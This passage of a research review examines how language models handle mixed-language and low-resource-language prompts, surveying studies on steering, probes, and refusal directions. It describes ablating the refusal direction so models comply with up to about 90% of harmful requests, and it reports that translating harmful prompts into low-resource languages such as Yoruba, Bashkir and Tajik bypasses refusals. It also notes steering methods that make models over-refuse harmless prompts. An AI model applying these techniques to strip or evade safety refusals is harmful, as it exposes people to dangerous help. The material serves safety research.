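Another measurement does suggest that the lean affects how the model processes the question. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Park and colleagues found that questions with an English frame shared more experts with the English version, and questions with the other frame shared more with the version in that language. Across individual questions, this preference correlated with Anchor Bias at 0.70.

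### Steering a question towards English

To test whether the lean causes errors, Park and colleagues pushed mixed questions towards English with a method they call CANVAS. The model first reads the question normally. At each layer in the last 30%, the method averages the activations of the English tokens into one vector c, the canvas. In a second pass, it blends this vector into the activation h of every token from the other language:

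h′ = (1 − α) h + α c

The strength α runs from 0.05 to 0.75 and is higher for questions that lean further from English.

CANVAS raised F1 in all 13 models tested, from an average of 8.8 to 9.6, and for most models the gain was larger with the non-English frame than with the English one. Pushing in a random direction raised F1 by only about 0.1 points. When asked in a Korean frame when the Great Fire damaged the Süleymaniye mosque, Llama-3.1-8B answered 2019, but with CANVAS it correctly answered 1660. CANVAS can also make a correct answer wrong, as when it changed 2018 to 2017 on a Spanish-framed question.

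The models had to answer in English, so a push towards English might only have helped them write the answer. Park and colleagues checked this by asking Qwen3.5-9B to answer in Korean or Spanish, and F1 still rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points.

In a more detailed comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B, CANVAS raised F1 from 6.81 to 8.75, but a shuffled canvas, unrelated to the question, reached 8.65, so the content of the question's own English words seems to contribute almost nothing. If the unrelated canvas also came from English tokens, a general push towards English might account for most of the gain, but a random push of the same size reached 8.18. The steering test shows that changing late activations can improve answers to mixed questions, but it is much weaker evidence that distance from English caused the errors.

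### Neurons that respond to mixing

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) looks at individual neurons in Aya-23-8B, a model trained on a more even balance of languages than most models. The researchers started with 998 sentences in French and Chinese, the base languages, and replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the words with translations into a mixed-in language, which was English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean.

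For each language pair, the researchers ranked neurons by how well their activity separated the mixed sentences from other text, then compared the top 1,000 across pairs. Two pairs with Chinese as the base shared 332 of these neurons on average, two pairs with French as the base shared 138, and pairs with different bases shared 83. The base language therefore mattered more than the one mixed in, though there were exceptions, such as French with Japanese and Chinese with Japanese, which shared 396.

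This roughly matches the effect of the frame in Anchor Bias, but it has the same weakness, because at the lower mixing rates the base language supplies most of the vocabulary as well as the word order. The word-for-word replacement also ignored context and often produced sentences that no bilingual person would write. A second method, which compared the most frequently active neurons, found slightly more sharing among French-based pairs than Chinese-based ones, the opposite of the first result. The differences were only around 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

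The result about depth is clearer. Most of the neurons that responded to mixing were in layers 27 to 31, with a spike in layer 31, the last layer. Trinley and colleagues conclude only that Aya-23 processes mixed input differently in its very late layers.

Weng and colleagues found that most of the push towards refusal words also comes from late layers. If mixing languages changes activations mostly in these layers, it could in principle disturb refusal more than harm detection. No one has shown this with these neurons, and different processes can share a layer without interfering.

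### Mixed Hindi and English in encoders

The mixed sentences discussed so far have been artificial. *Neither Here Nor There* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses 21,139 romanized sentences that mix Hindi and English, taken from existing collections, largely of social media. Each has an English version and a Hindi version in Devanagari, although many of the Hindi versions are machine translations.

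These results come from encoders such as mBERT and XLM-R, which turn text into vectors for purposes like search and classification. Unlike chat models, encoders don't write replies, aren't trained to refuse requests, and let each token draw on the words after it as well as those before it. The results therefore may not apply to chat models.

For each sentence, Mazumder and colleagues checked whether its translation had the highest dot product among 11 candidates, so guessing would succeed 9% of the time. The table gives success rates at the last layer, averaged over both directions. The "Hing" models are the same encoders with further training on Hindi-English text. For those marked "mixed", that training also included Hindi in Devanagari.

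| Encoder | English–Hindi | English–mixed | Hindi–mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 54% | 49% | 33% |
| Hing-mBERT | 33% | 62% | 27% |
| Hing-mBERT, mixed | 51% | 64% | 49% |
| XLM-R | 57% | 51% | 39% |
| Hing-RoBERTa | 21% | 69% | 20% |
| Hing-RoBERTa, mixed | 84% | 90% | 75% |

In the original mBERT and XLM-R, English and Hindi text match each other better than either matches the mixed text, so a code-switched sentence is not simply a midpoint between its two languages. Mazumder and colleagues describe it as lying at the edge of the representation space, weakly connected to both languages.

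The effect is small when averaged over all layers of XLM-R, where all three pairs succeed between 66% and 69% of the time. Script could also explain part of why mixed text matches English better than Hindi, since the mixed sentences share the Latin alphabet with English, while the Hindi sentences are in Devanagari.

### Does a truthfulness signal survive mixing?

A model could place mixed sentences in an unusual region of its representation space and still represent abstract properties the same way it does for single-language sentences. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested this with probes that predict whether a model's answer is faithful to a passage or made up.

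The dataset has 2,242 questions in Hindi, 1,190 in English and 2,242 in Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English), each with a passage that contains the answer. Singh made the Hinglish questions from the Hindi ones by replacing up to about 40% of the content words with English words from a dictionary. Pronouns, postpositions and other function words stayed in Hindi, so the grammatical frame is always Hindi. Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question, which gave 17,022 answers. An answer counted as faithful if its F1 score against the reference answer was at least 0.5 out of 1.

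Singh then trained linear probes on one language and tested them on Hinglish, using activations at the last token of the prompt or of the answer. The table gives their AUROC and, for comparison, the AUROC of the English probes on English.

| Model | Token | English probe on English | English probe on Hinglish | Hindi probe on Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | end of prompt | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
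| Llama-3.1-8B | end of answer | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | end of prompt | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | end of answer | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | end of prompt | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | end of answer | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The probes transferred well, with AUROC from 0.88 to 0.99, and scored at most 0.086 below probes that Singh trained on Hinglish. The Hindi probes did better than the English probes in every case, which is not surprising because the Hinglish questions are Hindi questions with some English words in them. The English probes are the harder test, and they still reached at least 0.88.

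However, the English probes did better on Hinglish than on English, which is odd if they detect the same property in both. The Hinglish labels may be easier to predict for some other reason. By Singh's measure, Mistral gave faithful answers to 61% of the English questions but only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi ones, which looks too low for questions whose answers are in the passage. The measure compares words, so if the reference is in Hindi, a correct answer in English gets no credit. The probes may therefore partly be predicting the language or form of the answer instead of its truth. With so few faithful answers, the AUROC values for Mistral and, to a lesser extent, Qwen are also noisy.

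Even so, these results make it less likely that mixing languages distorts a model's activations too much for them to be useful, at least when one language supplies the grammar and most of the words. Testing whether this also holds for harmful intent requires experiments on harmful code-switched prompts.

### Training on code-switched text

The distance between languages in a model can vary. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models of about 98 million parameters from scratch on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. They trained one set on ordinary documents. For another set, they first had a language model translate individual words in a third of the documents and whole sentences in another third, leaving the rest unchanged.

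One test of alignment used 997 sentences in each language and measured how often a sentence's nearest neighbour in another language was its translation. Between English and Chinese, the rate was 61.4% in models trained on code-switched text and 5.5% in models that were not. The models trained on code-switched text saw word-level mixing first, then sentence-level mixing, and finally single-language documents, and the alignment remained after that last stage.

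When Rooryck and colleagues replaced words with random ones from another language, the alignment did not appear, so placing words from two languages side by side was not enough to produce it. Coherent mixing helped even words that had never appeared in a foreign sentence, though somewhat less than words that had. The model seems to learn something more general than a list of translations.

This fits the encoder results if one takes script into account. Further training on romanized text alone brought the mixed sentences closer to English but weakened the alignment between English and Hindi, while the "mixed" version of Hing-RoBERTa, which was also trained on Devanagari, improved alignment for all three pairs. Mazumder and colleagues then trained encoders directly to bring the English, Hindi and mixed versions of each sentence closer together. This raised a score for how consistently classifiers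 detect hate speech across the three kinds of text, from 0.52 to 0.60 in mBERT and from 0.63 to 0.67 in XLM-R. Hate speech is the closest these experiments come to harmful content, but recognizing an abusive post is different from recognizing a request for dangerous help.

Closer representations may improve performance only slightly. In the models that Rooryck and colleagues trained, code-switched text raised the overall benchmark score by just 0.36 points, and only when the training stages came in order. They also cite a 2026 study by Shao and colleagues, which found that mixed-language documents matter less for translation than parallel texts do, and that models can do other cross-lingual tasks without either. None of the small models had safety training, so it remains open whether closer representations would help refusals carry over to mixed-language requests.

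## The refusal direction tested across languages

If a model had different refusal directions for English and Korean, a request mixing the two languages might score low on both, and a researcher who used only the English direction could miss part of the model's tendency to refuse. If the two directions are the same, one measurement works for both languages and may also work for the mixture.

Wang and colleagues tested whether refusal directions are the same across 14 languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the test with three more languages. Every prompt in both studies was in a single language, so applying the results to mixed-language prompts is an inference.

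### The same harmful requests in 14 languages

Wang and colleagues built PolyRefuse by translating the English prompts used in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* into 13 more languages with Google Translate, including German, Chinese, Thai, Korean and Yoruba. Because the requests are the same in every language, differences in refusals should come from the language or from translation errors. To check for these errors, they translated the prompts back into English and scored how close the meaning was to the original. Dutch scored 91 out of 100, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72, so some of the Yoruba prompts may have lost part of their harmful meaning.

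The test set has 572 harmful prompts per language. Replies were translated into English, and the classifier WildGuard labeled each one as a refusal or not. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 2.3% in French, 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B complied less often in all but one of the languages, but it still complied with 56.6% of the prompts in Yoruba.

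Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. They highlight compliance rates above 10% but don't use this as a strict cut-off. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 13.5% of the prompts in German, 14.9% in Chinese and 21.0% in Thai. All three still count as safety-aligned, and Yoruba is the only language that clearly does not.

### Choosing a direction, and the prompts left out

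Wang and colleagues applied the difference-in-means recipe to each language separately, again with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and kept the candidate direction whose ablation reduced refusal the most. To measure refusal without generating whole replies, they added up the probability P that the reply starts with a token typical of refusals in that language, such as "Ich" in German, and computed

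refusal score = ln(P) − ln(1 − P)

The score is 1.4 if P is 0.8, zero if P is 0.5, and −0.8 if P is 0.3.

They also rejected candidates that changed the model's first-token probabilities too much. This selection seems to have worked. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the chosen English direction reduced the refusal rate in English from 99% to 2%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. Ablating a rejected candidate from layer 3 left refusal at 55% and cut the score on a science exam from 52.4 to 32.8. A direction can therefore reflect a difference between harmful and harmless prompts without controlling refusal.

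Before computing the means, Wang and colleagues removed every harmful prompt with a negative refusal score, to make sure that the activations had to do with refusal. This left only harmful prompts that the model was already likely to refuse. The direction for Korean therefore describes how refused Korean requests differ from harmless ones, and harmful Korean requests that the model would have answered do not affect it. When the directions for two languages are parallel, the finding applies only to refused requests in each language.

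The filter leaves few prompts in languages where the model is badly aligned. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 17% of the harmful Yoruba prompts in the test set. At that rate, Wang and colleagues would have needed about 750 harmful prompts to end up with 128. The true number may differ because the refusal score depends only on the first token. For Llama in Yoruba, that token is "I", which could begin an English refusal or a Yoruba word.

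### Removing and adding refusal across languages

Ablating the English refusal direction raised compliance in every language tested, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. Gemma-2-9B's compliance in Yoruba, already 57%, rose to 87%.

Wang and colleagues extracted refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai and ablated each in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Compliance approached or exceeded 90% in all the safety-aligned languages, whichever language the direction came from. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The Thai result is especially useful because Thai shares neither a script nor a language family with English.

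They distinguish an English-centred hypothesis, that the English direction works in other languages, from a universal hypothesis, that a direction from any language the model can handle works about equally well. The Thai result supports the universal hypothesis as they define it, but it doesn't show that refusal is independent of English inside the model. If Thai requests triggered a refusal mechanism that the model had learned almost entirely from English, the difference in means over Thai prompts would pick up that same mechanism, and ablating the resulting direction would disable refusals in English too. This makes little difference for monitoring a model, since one direction would be enough in either case.

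Compliance here means only that the model did not refuse. After ablation, Gemma-2-9B responded to one harmful Korean request with something benign, and this still counted as compliance, though Wang and colleagues say such cases are a small fraction. Once a model's refusals are gone, how often it gives harmful answers can vary widely by language. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. It gave harmful answers to 75% of harmful prompts in English but 26% in German.

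In the opposite experiment, Wang and colleagues added the English refusal direction at one layer, which reduced Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages and to 28% in Yoruba. Adding the German or Thai direction had similar effects. However, these tests used only harmful prompts. In English, adding the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so the drop in compliance does not show that the models became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

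### Parallel directions, but weaker separation

To explain the transfer, Wang and colleagues compared each language's refusal direction with the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in every other language, at every layer. The cosine similarity was consistently high around the layer where they extracted the direction (about layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B). They describe the directions as approximately parallel.

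Layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B is also where Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions close together, so some of what the languages share at that layer could be a representation of harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model recognizes harm before it triggers a refusal, and that their analysis covers the second step.

If the refusal directions are parallel across languages, they can't explain why a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Korean. The paper's explanation is that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together in the model's activations in languages other than English. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, the harmful prompts that a model answered fell between the harmful ones it refused and the harmless ones.

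The researchers also ran a causal test. In each of six languages, they computed the average difference between a model's representations of the harmful prompts it answered and those it refused. Subtracting this difference from the representations of answered prompts reduced compliance from 100% to 25% or less. Adding it to those of refused prompts raised compliance from zero to between 20% and 100%. A prompt's position along this direction clearly affects refusal, but the experiment does not show that the answered prompts had their original positions because the model separated them poorly from harmless prompts.

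Wang and colleagues use silhouette scores to measure how tightly the harmful and harmless prompts cluster. The scores for six languages appear below, next to the share of harmful prompts that each model answered without intervention.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance | Silhouette | Qwen2.5-7B: compliance | Silhouette | Gemma-2-9B: compliance | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 9.6% | 0.389 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
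| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 13.5% | 0.241 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 14.9% | 0.196 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 21.0% | 0.214 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Korean | 29.2% | 0.253 | 23.4% | 0.223 | 7.9% | 0.287 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 74.0% | 0.288 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

English has the highest silhouette score and the lowest compliance in all three models, which fits the paper's account. The other languages mostly don't fit it. In Llama, Yoruba scores 0.317 and German 0.218, although Llama answers 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Among the five non-English languages, higher scores in Llama tend to go with more compliance. Yoruba also scores higher than German in Qwen, and it has the lowest score only in Gemma.

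Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to a compact cluster of harmful prompts that is still poorly separated from the harmless cluster. Such a cluster can score well because the silhouette formula divides the difference between a prompt's average distances to the two groups by the larger distance. If a typical German prompt has an average distance of 3 to its own group and 4 to the other, its score is (4 − 3)/4, or 0.25. A Yoruba prompt with distances of 2 and 2.9 would score higher, at (2.9 − 2)/2.9, or 0.31, even though the Yoruba groups are closer together. Refusal presumably depends on how far a prompt lies along one particular direction, whereas the silhouette score combines all directions and ignores the overall scale.

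The silhouette score alone does not predict refusal. Wang and colleagues may still be right that harmful prompts in poorly aligned languages don't reach far enough along the refusal direction, but testing this requires measuring each prompt's projection onto that direction.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse with very little training text, and also the one that behaved differently. To find out whether this was peculiar to Yoruba, Ivanova translated the dataset into Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). On a scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Belarusian is in class 3, the same as Thai, while Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1, below Yoruba. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik, checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least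 confident about Bashkir.

All the experiments used one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Without intervention, it complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova calls Belarusian partially aligned and Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik strongly misaligned. Wang and colleagues accepted Thai as aligned in Qwen2.5-7B, where the rate was 21.0%, not much lower than the Belarusian rate here.

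Raw compliance after ablation is misleading for Bashkir and Tajik. If a model already answers 92% of harmful prompts, ablation can add at most 8 points, and a direction that does nothing at all will still appear to produce 92% compliance. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling effect by asking what fraction of the possible increase took place:

Δ = (c_post − c_base) / (1 − c_base)

Here c_base is the compliance rate before ablation and c_post the rate after it. A Δ of 1 means that ablation removed all remaining refusals, and 0 means that it removed none. When the English direction is ablated on Belarusian prompts, compliance goes from 0.247 to 0.998:

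Δ = (0.998 − 0.247) / (1 − 0.247) = 0.751 / 0.753 ≈ 0.997

When the Bashkir direction is ablated on Bashkir prompts, compliance falls from 0.879 to 0.722:

Δ = (0.722 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = −0.157 / 0.121 ≈ −1.30

The same formula gives a value for every combination of source and target.

| Source of the direction | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
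| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Ablating the English direction (the English row) adds only 10 points to compliance in Bashkir and 7 in Tajik, but it removes over 80% of the few refusals the model gave in those languages before ablation. When the model does refuse in Bashkir, the refusal appears to depend on the same direction as in English.

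The Bashkir and Tajik directions work much less well. Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably change refusal in any target language. That is fair for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik, since ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English, both far beyond sampling error. The Tajik direction seems to capture a fair amount of whatever controls refusal.

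The values in the last two columns are also less precise than they look. The model refused only 8% of Tajik prompts before ablation, so a change of one percentage point shifts Δ by 0.125, compared with about 0.01 for English. The 0.13 for Belarusian on Bashkir could easily be zero. The −1.30 is large enough to be real, so ablating the supposed refusal direction for Bashkir made the model refuse more often in Bashkir. This may be because the ablation damaged the model's ability to use the language, which led it to give more replies that WildGuard misclassified as refusals.

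Adding the English direction again helped most where the model was already fairly safe. Compliance fell from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

### Why the source language matters

The asymmetry makes sense if a model has roughly one refusal mechanism, which some languages trigger more often than others. Estimating the refusal direction from prompts in one language requires enough prompts that the model refuses. If it refuses only a few, the difference in means mostly reflects other differences between harmful and harmless prompts, such as topic and wording.

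An invented example shows how quickly the estimate gets worse. Suppose each refused prompt has an extra vector R of length 10, and all harmful prompts also differ from harmless ones by a vector T of length 5, at right angles to R. If the model refuses a share p of the harmful prompts, the difference in means is

pR + T

and its cosine with the true refusal direction is

10p / √((10p)² + 5²)

The cosine is 0.88 for p = 0.95, about the share of prompts that Qwen2.5-14B refuses in English, and 0.23 for p = 0.12, the share it refuses in Bashkir. Ablating the estimate for p = 0.95 removes most of R in any language where R occurs, while ablating the estimate for p = 0.12 removes mainly T, so the model still refuses even in the language that supplied the prompts.

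The filter on refusal scores should prevent this by raising p close to 1. But the model refuses so few Bashkir prompts that the filtered sample could be very small, and chance differences among the remaining prompts could obscure the refusal signal. At layer 30, the layer used for English, Ivanova found a cosine of about −0.01 between the Bashkir and English directions. The similarity to English was greatest at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. Ivanova interprets this as a refusal signal stored at a different depth. Showing that this signal affects refusals would require intervening with directions from those layers.

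Results for Yoruba fit the same explanation. Directions from Yoruba transferred poorly overall, but they transferred better in Gemma-2-9B, the model that refused most often in Yoruba. Refusal rate can't fully explain transfer, though, because Qwen2.5-14B refused slightly less often in Tajik than in Bashkir, and the Tajik direction still transferred better.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found that the English refusal direction was far from parallel to those in four African languages (Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili). They tested Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At layer 16, nearly all the cosines with English were between −0.15 and 0.15. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46.

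They also calculated how much of the English direction each language retains. If r_en and r_l are the differences in means before anyone scales them to length 1, the retained share is

(r_en · r_l) / (r_en · r_en)

which equals the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the two lengths. Swahili in Llama retains 27%. Given the cosine of 0.46, its harmful–harmless difference must be about 59% as long as the English one, so harmful Swahili prompts both point partly elsewhere and move less far. For the other combinations, the retained share was below 10%.

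Wang and colleagues measured something different, so the two results may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. Oppong and colleagues averaged over all the harmful prompts in each language, including those the model would have answered. In languages where a model seldom refuses, we would expect a low cosine, as in the invented example, even if the model has only one refusal direction. Consistent with this, native speakers who read Llama's replies judged that it handled harmful requests better in Swahili, where the cosine was high, than in the other three languages. Oppong and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results leave open whether the English direction would still control the refusals that do occur.

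Within each language, literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the harmful prompts gave almost the same direction, with cosines from 0.95 to 0.996. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models understand the harmful content but don't connect it to refusal. However, both calculations subtract the same set of harmless prompts, so any general difference between the harmful and harmless sets makes the two directions more alike, whether or not the model recognizes harm.

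### What parallel directions imply for a mixed prompt

For requests that mix two safety-aligned languages, such as English and German, these results are mainly useful for measurement. An activation x should have about the same projection on the English refusal direction as on the German one, so a researcher doesn't have to decide which language the prompt belongs to. A low projection is then less likely to come from using the wrong language's direction. Ablating the refusal direction would probably also reduce refusals of mixed requests, since it does so across scripts and language families.

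The score itself is harder to predict. We can learn from parallel directions which way harmful prompts differ from harmless ones, but not where a particular prompt ends up. An imaginary model might refuse at a score of 5 or more, with harmful requests averaging 7 in English and 5.5 in German. A mixed request halfway between them would score 6.25, and the model would refuse it. But code-switched sentences did not behave like midpoints in the encoders that Mazumder and colleagues tested, and an error in the early layers could leave the mixed request at 3.4, too low for a refusal, without making the English and German directions any less parallel.

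When one of the languages is strongly misaligned, even the choice of refusal direction is less certain. The English direction is the best available because it controlled most of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and Tajik, but none of these studies tested it on sentences that combined either language with English.

A direct test would run code-switched versions of the PolyRefuse prompts through the same models, record their refusal scores, and check whether the harmful–harmless difference in mixed text is parallel to the English one. Filtering out mixed prompts with negative refusal scores would discard the requests that the model fails to refuse. Researchers would also need a separate harmfulness score for each prompt.

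## Harm recognised but not refused: a finding and its challenge

When a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Swahili, it may have missed the harm in Swahili, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. Wang and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because they found that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) argues that models often do recognise the harm. In its experiments, harmful prompts in low-resource languages were still distinguishable from harmless ones in the model's internal representations, even when the model did not refuse them.

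Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that this finding depends on the choice of harmless prompts. When they used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, much of the separation disappeared in low-resource languages. Neither study tested mixed-language prompts.

### Refusals and harmfulness scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and sorted them by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The ten languages with more than 1% count as high-resource, and the seven with 0.1% to 1% count as medium-resource. The six low-resource languages are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

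| Model | Harmful prompts refused: high | Medium | Low | Harmless prompts refused: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Some languages differ sharply from the averages. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than a harmless one. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini judged which replies were refusals, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of 600 replies in the low-resource languages. Most of its errors came from counting other replies as refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower.

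These are fairly old models, and the gap varies a lot among newer ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated harmful prompts into up to 60 languages and counted how often models gave an unsafe answer. This is a stricter test than counting non-refusals, since a confused reply doesn't count as unsafe. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the rate was 0% on the original English prompts and 13.7% on the translations. Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 1% on both, and Llama-3.3-70B did worse in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Neuwinger and colleagues did not examine activations, so we can't tell from their results why the models differ.

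Aziz and colleagues computed a direction from the difference in mean activations at the final token, pooling prompts from the ten high-resource languages. They call a prompt's projection onto this direction its harmfulness score.

The direction came only from high-resource languages, but it also ranked prompts well in the others. Its AUROC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages, including several cases where the model refused few of the harmful prompts. However, in all three models, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages.

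A uniform drop like this doesn't change AUROC, but it can stop a model from refusing if harmful English prompts score high enough to trigger refusal and harmful Khmer prompts don't.

### Adding the direction back

If low scores cause the missing refusals, raising the scores should bring refusals back. Aziz and colleagues added the direction, v, at one layer and increased the strength λ from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Refusals of harmful prompts in low-resource languages recovered, but they peaked at a larger λ than refusals in high-resource languages did.

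The evidence supports the abstract's claim that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of these failures. The title goes further, calling them failures of action and not of representation. But a score that is too low, and that needs a larger push before the model refuses, looks more like harm that the model represents too weakly.

It is also uncertain whether v measures recognition of harm. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where ablating v reduced refusals the most, which is close to the standard method for finding a refusal direction. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 10, not far from layer 12, where Chua and colleagues found the harmfulness and refusal directions close together. If v is partly a refusal direction, that would explain why adding it produces refusals. A score from the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues found a separate harmfulness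 signal, would be better evidence of recognition.

At least in English, a model can represent harmful intent without refusing the request. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested small models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. Harmful prompts were as easy to detect in these models as in the ordinary versions, and AUROC differed by at most 0.003.

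### A gate that decides when to push

To be useful, a method has to push on harmful prompts only. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier for this purpose, which they call a few-shot latent gate. It works in four steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each high-resource language and find the ten dimensions that best capture all of them.
2. Reduce each prompt's activation to its coordinates in those ten dimensions, and train a logistic regression to tell harmful from harmless. The training data are prompts in high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless ones in the target language.
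3. Choose a threshold for the classifier's score on the same data.
4. While the model generates its reply, add v if the prompt's score is above the threshold, and ablate v if it is below.

The strength of the push also comes from the high-resource languages. It is the upper quartile of their harmful prompts' scores minus the lower quartile of their harmless prompts' scores.

The measure of success is selectivity, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused. A model that refuses everything has a selectivity of 0. The table compares the gate with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, which Aziz and colleagues adapted to the same data. All figures are averages over the six low-resource languages and three models.

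| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Few-shot latent gate | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST does no better than no intervention, and AdaSteer makes the models refuse more than half of all harmless prompts. Comparing the gate with no intervention is therefore more informative. The gate gains about 20 points over that baseline without reducing scores on a multilingual test of general knowledge.

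The target-language examples matter more for some models than for others. With training data from high-resource languages only, the gate raised selectivity from 15.3 to 38.6 in Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 in Gemma, but lowered it from 26.6 to 19.0 in Llama. Adding the 64 examples raised Llama's selectivity to 41.5. In Llama, the threshold from high-resource languages is therefore wrong for low-resource ones, but a few examples are enough to correct it.

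The remaining failures also differ between models. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered, the gate had labelled 94% harmless. Of those that Qwen still answered, the gate had labelled 68% harmful and added v. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. The most striking case is Qwen in Amharic, where the gate flagged 84% of harmful prompts but the model refused only 32%.

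This is the paper's best evidence for harm that is detectable but doesn't lead to refusal. However, native speakers who read Qwen2.5's Amharic replies for Oppong and colleagues found the text badly corrupted, and a model that can't write Amharic may also fail to write a refusal in it.

### Easy and hard negatives

Measuring whether a model detects harm also requires harmless prompts as negatives. PolyRefuse takes these from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They are easy negatives because they differ from harmful requests in topic, vocabulary and style, and a probe could use any of these differences to separate the two sets without detecting harm.

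Some of the differences are trivial. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, one of the sources of PolyRefuse, always end with a full stop, while Alpaca instructions usually don't. The full stop alone separates the two sets almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the full stops before running any tests. A cue like this could easily remain after translation into Khmer. Balani and Panda found that even prompt length separates AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.688.

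A hard negative is a harmless prompt worded to resemble a harmful one. The best-known collection is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe English questions, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe counterparts made by slightly editing the safe ones. *XSTest* was originally built to find models that refuse too much because they react to single words.

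*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows how much the choice of negatives matters in English. Schwarz fitted harmfulness directions in five models on AdvBench and Alpaca, then applied them unchanged to 70 pairs, each matching a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.701 and 0.860. The thresholds were even less useful. They still caught at least 94% of harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of legitimate ones.

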